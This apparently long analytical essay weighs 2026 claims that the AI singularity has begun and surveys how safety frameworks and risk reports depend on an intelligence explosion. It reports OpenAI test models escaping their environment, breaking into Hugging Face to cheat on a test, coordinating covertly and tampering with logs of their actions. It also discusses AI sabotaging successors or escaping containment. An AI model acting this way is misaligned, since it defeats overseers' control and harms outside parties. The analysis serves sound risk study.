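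Altman never explains what the event horizon is or how he knows that humanity has crossed it. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But Altman wrote that today's tools are not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". His podcast remarks, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), don't include that qualification. He says there that he and his colleagues are now in the moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

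Musk's July post was a reply to a post about recent advances in AI. About a week later, he added that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This claim is closest to one of the minor definitions of the singularity in Sandberg's survey, the mere emergence of superhuman intelligence. It doesn't establish when the singularity began, because machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago.

The payments company Stripe has the most modest definition. Stripe (2026) calls the singularity "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" and says its founders simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new companies. This is the accelerating-change sense of the term, with the inflection marking when the singularity began.

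Clark made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, introduces the text of his lecture by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". The lecture was inspired by AI starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Kahn reports that Clark cited Vinge for the idea of a moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to follow, which is a mild version of the prediction horizon. Clark also described a feedback loop, summarised by Asianet Newsable (2026), in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support still better AI. He said there was now "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun, but he expected the general speed-up of science to happen in the coming years.

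Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined "singularity". His complaint is fair to Altman and Musk but less fair to Clark and Stripe's founders, who gave some idea of what they meant. Marcus considers Hassabis's "foothills" safer. Hassabis was describing something near rather than under way, and according to Shivam, he treated current AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

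### A bend in the curve

In Kurzweil's sense, technology has been accelerating since long before computers existed, so it means little to say that the acceleration began in 2026. Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth raises almost the same observation as an objection. Every point on an exponential curve looks like this, so the impression, like Kurzweil's "knee", is no evidence that the present is special. The present would mark a beginning only if the growth rate itself had changed.

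Stripe told Kahn that, starting in January 2026, incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled. It also said that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, its largest increase ever, and that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

These changes are large, but they describe Stripe's customers, and the letter says that businesses on Stripe outgrow the economy partly because innovative companies are more likely to choose it. National figures show a similar but smaller change. An analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% growth in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute thinks AI agents have made it easier to run a company alone. If so, the rate of new firms could rise once and then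 level off, and a few months of data can't distinguish that from continuing acceleration. Many of the new firms may also produce very little.

The gaps between model releases have also shrunk. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes, in which Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73 to the one after. But companies choose their version numbers partly for marketing. METR's measurements at Anthropic are much better evidence of a bend, though they cover only one company.

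Acceleration is harder to find in the wider economy. Altman wrote that some scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive. Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled too. Zvi replied with a list of reasons from an AI model, including that contracts fix pay in advance and that employers keep part of the gain, so wages may lag by years. Marcus points out that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly begun to hire people back. Both objections are evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed work but, like Nordhaus's tests, they are weak evidence about the pace of research inside AI companies.

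Clark's lecture included projections by Anthropic's economists for the American economy in 2030. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) gives the details, in 2025 prices:

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No additional effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | – |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

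The $44 trillion figure used in headlines comes from the extreme scenario, the only one that includes a singularity. In that scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year by about 2030. That would be extraordinarily fast for a rich country, but the economy would still take almost five years to double at that rate. Even Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years. The modest scenario would be hard to notice in national statistics. When Clark announced that the singularity had begun, his company's economists considered it possible that AI would add less than 2% to GDP by the end of the decade.

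### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

Vinge's horizon is a limit on prediction, so anyone who has crossed it should be unable to predict what comes next. Yet the executives who say we have crossed it still make forecasts. In June 2025, Altman predicted that AI systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first forecast held up. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. Altman's success in predicting a year ahead fits poorly with his metaphor of being past the event horizon.

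Clark called his Bangkok lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*. Five months earlier, in a lecture at Oxford, he asked how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity", and then listed dated predictions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, expects people and an AI system to make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027, and useful two-legged robots to work alongside tradespeople a year later.

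The evidence better supports the weaker claim that forecasting is getting harder. Stripe's founders write that nobody can know specifically how AI will reshape the world and that events have already falsified many predictions by wise people. The $10 trillion gap between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios also suggests a lot of uncertainty. But people were very uncertain about the effects of electricity and the internet too. Vinge attributed his horizon to minds that humans could not understand, and nobody in the table claims that such minds exist yet.

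The best evidence for Clark's own criterion, that people struggle to keep up with science, comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn writes that mathematicians will need months and perhaps years to work through the proofs. Here an AI system does seem to have produced results faster than experts can absorb them. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. Clark sees the same thing spreading, and in *Import AI 480* describes how an AI science company proved a conjecture in quantum theory, commenting that such results are quickly becoming unremarkable.

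In comments to Business Insider, quoted by The Week, Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole. Someone who falls in glides over the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right that there would be no obvious sign, the normality of daily life in 2026 is no argument against Altman's claim. But Altman would then find it equally hard to know that the crossing had happened. Physicists can use a theory of gravity to calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, and no comparable theory of AI progress exists.

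### A loop that people still run

In Good's sense, the singularity has begun only if AI is improving AI so strongly that years of progress fit into months. METR's findings at Anthropic fall well short of that, and the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the feedback could not yet sustain itself. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety research problem, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. Even in that experiment, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

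The executives themselves also expect the loop to close in the future. Stuart Russell told Business Insider that he did not think the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman thought so either. He pointed out that Altman had recently said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Clark's Oxford predictions include AI systems designing their own successors in December 2028. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also told Business Insider that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

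Clark can answer that he only said "early stages", and that little seems to be happening at the start of any explosion. This is reasonable, but it makes his statement depend on what happens next. Historians may well date the start to 2026 if AI systems do begin to design their successors in 2028 and progress takes off, but if progress levels off in 2027, the same events will look like a good year for AI. His statement is therefore a forecast, and it needs the same support as any other forecast of an intelligence explosion.

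Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that current systems are the wrong kind of system to start a singularity. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it, so the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems that July learned nothing from doing so. Models help write training data and code, but only within processes that people start. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, though he noted that they cannot yet learn continually. He compared working with them to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

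Fixed weights are probably less of an obstacle than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's machine designs a better machine without having to change itself. A company could run a complete loop with models that never learn after training, as long as each one produced the next. Their stronger argument is that people start and direct every round, but human involvement is a matter of degree and, by Anthropic's estimates, is already changing.

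Riemer and Peter also deny that machines can "surpass" people in general, because no single scale measures the abilities of both. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. This weakens Musk's version of the claim, which relies on a list of superhuman abilities. It matters less to the feedback loop version, for which skill at AI research might be enough.

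Marcus tests the claim against Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, writing a legal brief with no invented cases and making a Nobel-quality discovery. By his count, current AI can do at most two of the ten. That is a good reason to deny that anyone has built such a machine. But the newer argument about automated research doesn't depend on one, so AI's failure at a task like screenwriting wouldn't refute it.

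### The Hugging Face attack

Altman and Musk made their July remarks just after OpenAI disclosed a security breach, and much of the discussion was about the breach. During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on the test. According to Shivam, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, was the only person whose comments Business Insider collected who agreed with Altman. He thought AI had already "slipped from our control".

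Brian Jackson, a technology analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), accepts that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity, but says the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models in this case were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the breach showed incompetence in network security, since engineers build secure test environments all the time.

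Neither side's argument has much to do with the three main senses of "singularity". A model can escape because it is badly secured, even if progress isn't accelerating, and an intelligence explosion could begin in a laboratory that no model ever escapes from. The attack is important instead as evidence about how well companies control their systems.

Marcus argues that people have not lost control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off". He adds that greed is the main reason they don't, which weakens his argument. In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow development down, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If every company is able to stop but none will, people have only limited control. However, companies and countries have had the same problem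 with fossil fuels and weapons, so this does not show that a singularity has begun.

### Whether the word is a sales pitch

Critics attribute these announcements to self-interest. Crowcroft says that Musk and the AI companies are talking nonsense "to keep the hype afloat". The newsletter Faster, Please!, which is sympathetic to rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* and reads his essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform.

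The Stripe letter fits this explanation best. In it, Stripe told investors that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, in its largest acquisition ever. The founders say that the singularity appears to be speeding up Stripe's core business and that private ownership is a growing advantage in such unpredictable times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that any sale of shares to the public was on hold indefinitely. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* notes that the letter's readers were "locked-in shareholders" and mocks its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". Investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants to build self-improving AI.

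Other facts fit less well. Huang would gain as much as anyone from excitement about AI, but he calls the singularity made up. Stripe did not invent its claim for the acquisition, because Patrick Collison was already counting the days on stage in April, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. That was also a company event, though. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August to concentrate on the future of AGI, which suggests he believes what he says about it.

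Clark is the most difficult case for the critics. He said at Oxford that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. On a panel the day before his Bangkok lecture, he compared AI development to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and asked for regulation. A company that only wanted sales would have little reason to ask for limits on its product. But a warning can also advertise the product by making it sound powerful. In Boston 25 News' *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026), Clark complains that the law regulates his children's toys more than "the literal superintelligence" he works on.

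Motives matter mainly because the executives have seen unreleased models and internal data that the public has not. If they were disinterested, their confidence would be some evidence. Since they are not, an outsider's assessment of the same material, such as METR's at Anthropic, is much stronger evidence.

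## How far AI risk assessments rest on an intelligence explosion

The executives who announced the singularity did so in speeches, posts and interviews. Governments and AI companies act on more formal texts, such as expert assessments, safety policies and codes of practice. These texts tend to avoid the word "singularity". Many discuss AI that speeds up AI research, but they differ a lot in how much of their reasoning depends on this happening.

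Suppose there is no intelligence explosion, so AI research never speeds itself up and AI keeps improving at today's pace. Some of the dangers these writers describe would disappear, some would come later, and others would be just as serious.

### Assessments by governments and researchers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team that wrote it, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole. It says that if each advance that speeds up AI research also helps to produce the next one, "decades of progress could happen in years". It mentions this feedback loop mainly to explain why governments can't plan for a single future, and most of the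 dangers it lists have other causes.

They also include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and treat all four as plausible:

- Progress stalls. AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress slows. AI works like a useful assistant that can browse the web and use a computer.
- Progress continues. AI does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month.
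- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though it mostly still lags behind them at physical work.

Only the last scenario relies on AI contributing more and more to its own development. Even in that scenario, the OECD compares the AI of 2030 to a human remote worker, which is far less capable than the ultraintelligent machine Good described. Bengio and colleagues found very little evidence on whether AI's contribution to its own development would make progress accelerate, but they wrote before METR investigated Anthropic.

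The main conclusion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They gave only about even odds that AI research would accelerate itself through better software.

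Their calculation starts from total research effort, human and AI combined. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires this effort to grow about 600-fold, almost doubling every year, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, growing about 2.5-fold each year, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They then consider a cautious case in which the largest training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and no software feedback loop starts. More efficient algorithms and more chips for running AI would still multiply AI research effort by five each year, or by about ten million over the decade.

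The conclusion therefore holds without an intelligence explosion, but it requires AI that can replace human researchers and enough extra thinking to make up for slow experiments. The allowance for experiments is a guess. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, as Thorstad suspects, no amount of thinking is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average across fields, so very fast fields could make up for slow ones. That is true, but a century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and computer science would probably produce fewer new weapons and upheavals than the century after 1925 did.

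MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about such a decade because people would not speed up with the technology. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. They expect a rapid series of such decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the power of whoever controls superintelligence. People would have to make some of these decisions before anyone had a trustworthy superintelligence to ask for advice.

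Genewein and colleagues are unusual in using the old word openly. They head one passage "Is the Singularity near?" and answer that nobody can say for certain how the trend will continue. They note that people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even when no equation gives an infinite value. Recursive self-improvement is one of their four routes to superintelligence, and they divide it into three mechanisms:

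- AI writes better code and designs for the next AI system, which they compare to genetic evolution.
- AI produces proofs, tools and worked solutions that later systems can learn from, which they compare to human culture.
- AI agents specialise, which saves resources that can support more agents and further specialisation.

They think self-improvement could fizzle out if nobody can evaluate the results as fast as AI produces them.

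Much of the upheaval they foresee does not require the best AI systems to improve. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, which they consider a conservative estimate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. In one of their examples, today's best systems can find nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and draft repairs for them. If almost anyone could afford such a search, many people could also use it to find flaws to exploit.

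### Thresholds in company policies

Company safety policies rely on the idea more directly, because some of them treat faster AI progress as a danger in itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels and covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

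The 2025 version of the framework sets the Critical level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. AI would reach that level with a superhuman research agent, or with several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the fivefold test comes too late, because seven months at five times the old pace could produce about three years of progress before OpenAI acts. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. In the safety document for its model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of these categories with no outside evaluators. The post proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body as judge. This test is more concrete, but two months of work is about 330 hours, far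 beyond what METR's current tests can measure.

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by May 2026. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it can fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI scales up. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It admitted that this was becoming difficult to say with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

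Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. The new threshold requires AI to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, the company clarified that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, so doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which seems very close to this threshold. But METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI, and its baseline began in March 2024. If progress after that date was already faster than in 2018–2024, the acceleration would look larger against Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline. Whether a company has crossed such a threshold therefore depends heavily on how it measures progress.

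The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of levels. One is for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with EU law. The code's long list of capabilities that may create systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research. Chan and colleagues, citing the code and two American state laws, complain that reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure.

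Removing the explosion affects the documents very differently:

| Document | Terms for the idea | Role of the idea | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A plain description of AI speeding up AI research | One reason why progress up to 2030 is uncertain | Nearly all the risks |
| OpenAI's framework | "Self-improvement" | A category with its own safeguards | The biological, chemical and cyber categories |
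| Anthropic's policy | "AI R&D", "acceleration" | A threshold for the pace of progress | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Acceleration and automation of AI research | Two capability levels | Levels for misuse, such as cyberattacks |
| EU code of practice | Automated AI research, self-improvement | One possible source of systemic risk | The other sources |
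| MacAskill and Moorhouse | "Intelligence explosion" | Makes an already fast decade faster | A century of progress in a decade, if AI can replace researchers |
| Genewein and colleagues | "Singularity", "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" | One of four routes to superintelligence | The other three routes, and cheap automated work |
| Chan and colleagues | "Intelligence explosion" | The main subject | Most of the dangers, but with more time to respond |

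It is harder to say how common these terms are in AI research as a whole. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that Good's word "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious research and that researchers now prefer terms such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI", but gives no counts. Without a year-by-year count of the terms in papers, any claim that they are dying out or coming back rests on impressions.

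### What an explosion would make worse

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would increase the risks of advanced AI in three ways. It could move faster than society can adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and destroy the checks that stop one group from dominating the rest.

Society could fall behind because AI speeds up some things more than others. AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Attack and defence may keep pace better in computer security, where both are largely digital. The order of events also matters, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might arrive before anyone has worked out how to prevent its misuse.

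Oversight could weaken because people doing less of the research would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with bad goals could sabotage the development of its successors or escape the systems meant to contain it. Chan and colleagues point to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

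Existing checks on power work only as long as no state, company or branch of government can vastly outthink the others. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Within a country, people with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. In the longer run, the leaders of a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

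Only the danger of society falling behind comes from speed alone. If AI took over all AI research and progress stayed at today's pace, people would still lose track of the work and lose the skills to evaluate it. The danger to checks on power depends on how far one group gets ahead of the others. An intelligence explosion shared by many rivals might weaken those checks less than a modest acceleration that one company kept secret.

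Chan and colleagues add reasons why the outcome might be milder. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technologies. Rivals might quickly copy any advance, and AI might speed up work on safety.

They still want governments to prepare now, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Their proposals have three aims:

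- Learn what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require them to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and any incidents with internal systems. Independent inspectors could test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way American agencies supervise nuclear plants and banks.
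- Be able to slow an explosion down or direct it. Governments could set conditions for scaling up automated research, such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres and to check that other countries are keeping an agreement.
- Prepare for the effects. This includes emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks, rules for governments' own use of AI, and giving citizens AI tools that help them detect and challenge unlawful uses.

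They warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

Better reporting would be useful even if there were no intelligence explosion, since outsiders lack most of the relevant data. A limit on capability gains would be harder to justify in that case, because it would also delay the benefits of AI. Any measure that takes effect at the start of an explosion also requires defining when one has started, which Chan and colleagues admit is "tricky".

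### Risks that need no explosion

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because it is already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that criminals and groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. These dangers depend on what AI can do, and the speed of its progress matters mainly because it affects how much time people have to build defences.

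*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system seizing power and without any sudden jump in capability. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, they have less reason to serve people. Each step might look sensible to those who take it, since a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does.

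The argument is weaker where people keep legal power over institutions that no longer need their work, as retired people do when they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect such power to erode too, because the economy, culture and the state influence one another, but how quickly is very uncertain.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with many smaller harms that accumulate. Disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption could weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. This scenario requires only that the harms arrive faster than people repair the damage, but it is hard to test because a society strained by AI is usually strained by other things as well.

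The arguments that need an explosion are mostly the older ones, in which a single project gets one chance to set its machine's goals and then surpasses every rival within days or weeks. What people should watch for depends on whether they accept these arguments or ones that don't need an explosion, because a company could stay below every threshold for automated research while its products slowly replaced people throughout the economy.

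### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. (Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits. The questions covered how AI might automate research, whether companies would release such systems to the public, and what governments should do.

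| View | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| It would amplify other risks from AI | 18 |
| Progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| It could concentrate power | 6 |
| AI systems will not improve themselves recursively | 2 |

The numbers in the first and fourth rows add up to 36, so at least 11 of the 25 must have both called automated research one of the most serious risks and expressed doubts about explosive growth. Their worry evidently didn't depend on being confident that research would accelerate.

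The participants used "singularity", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. One researcher at a leading company defended the oldest of these terms, saying that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", and compared it to an event horizon, which is close to Vinge's meaning.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, which have an incentive to impress investors.

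The participants disagreed about fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One pointed out that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds have this problem. Several participants preferred requiring companies to report what they are doing. Many expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 17 of 25, but its results section gives it as half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

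None of these figures shows what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts, and people with no interest in the subject had little reason to take part. The researchers also defined an intelligence explosion for participants as exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually needs no human help. Steady exponential growth meets this definition, whereas Chan and colleagues require a dramatic acceleration. Participants who agreed that an explosion is possible were therefore agreeing to a weaker claim than it seems.

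AI Impacts has asked a much larger group about a stricter claim, that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Since 2016, a majority of respondents have given this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but a large minority have thought it unlikely. The question doesn't cover when AI will be able to do that work, so a respondent could accept the argument and still not expect such AI until the next century.

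### The critics

El Louadi, an information-systems researcher at the University of Tunis, makes the bluntest case against an intelligence explosion. Sixty years after Good's article, he writes, nobody has seen a machine keep improving itself without human help. People designed every major new AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and performance rose smoothly as they spent more on computation. He adds that annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

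The test scores are weak evidence because they are capped at 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. Sixty years without an explosion is also weaker evidence than it seems. Good described what would happen once machines could outdo people at designing machines, and until very recently AI could do little of that work. Believers and sceptics alike should therefore have expected no explosion during that time.

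The evidence has also changed since El Louadi wrote in November 2025. METR found a recent acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. But nobody has shown that the feedback can sustain itself. El Louadi's narrower claim, that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, was still true a year later.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI keeps improving, it will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Developers have to turn each new method into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which takes longest where mistakes are most dangerous. An example from Bengio and colleagues supports this argument. Medical AI that matches human experts in research studies often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Narayanan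 and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build powerful AI.

This is a good argument against expecting a century of progress in a decade, which would require drug trials, factories and institutions to move very fast. It works less well against a feedback loop inside AI companies, because a developer can use a new model for research almost as soon as it exists. Some of the dangers don't depend on wider adoption either. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

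Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the movement behind the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of related ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym names these ideologies, which include Extropianism and singularitarianism. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

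Their history is partly right, since the Singularity Institute did grow out of the Extropian movement. But the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Economists can estimate the returns to research effort without taking a view on humanity's destiny, and many people who now take an intelligence explosion seriously have no connection with the Extropians. The objection about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history. Anyone who fears losing oversight of automated research has reason to agree with it.

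El Louadi also calls the fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction from surveillance, job losses and the power of a few large companies. He fears that it diverts money and attention from these problems, that people will accept present harm to avoid a future disaster, and that the leading firms will present themselves as the only credible experts on safety. He doesn't measure any of these effects. Chan and colleagues share his concern about corporate power, but he thinks a few companies already have too much, while they fear that an intelligence explosion would make the problem far worse. The outside inspectors they propose would limit the companies' control over what the public knows. But Chan's co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so El Louadi's worry about who writes the rules is hard to dismiss.
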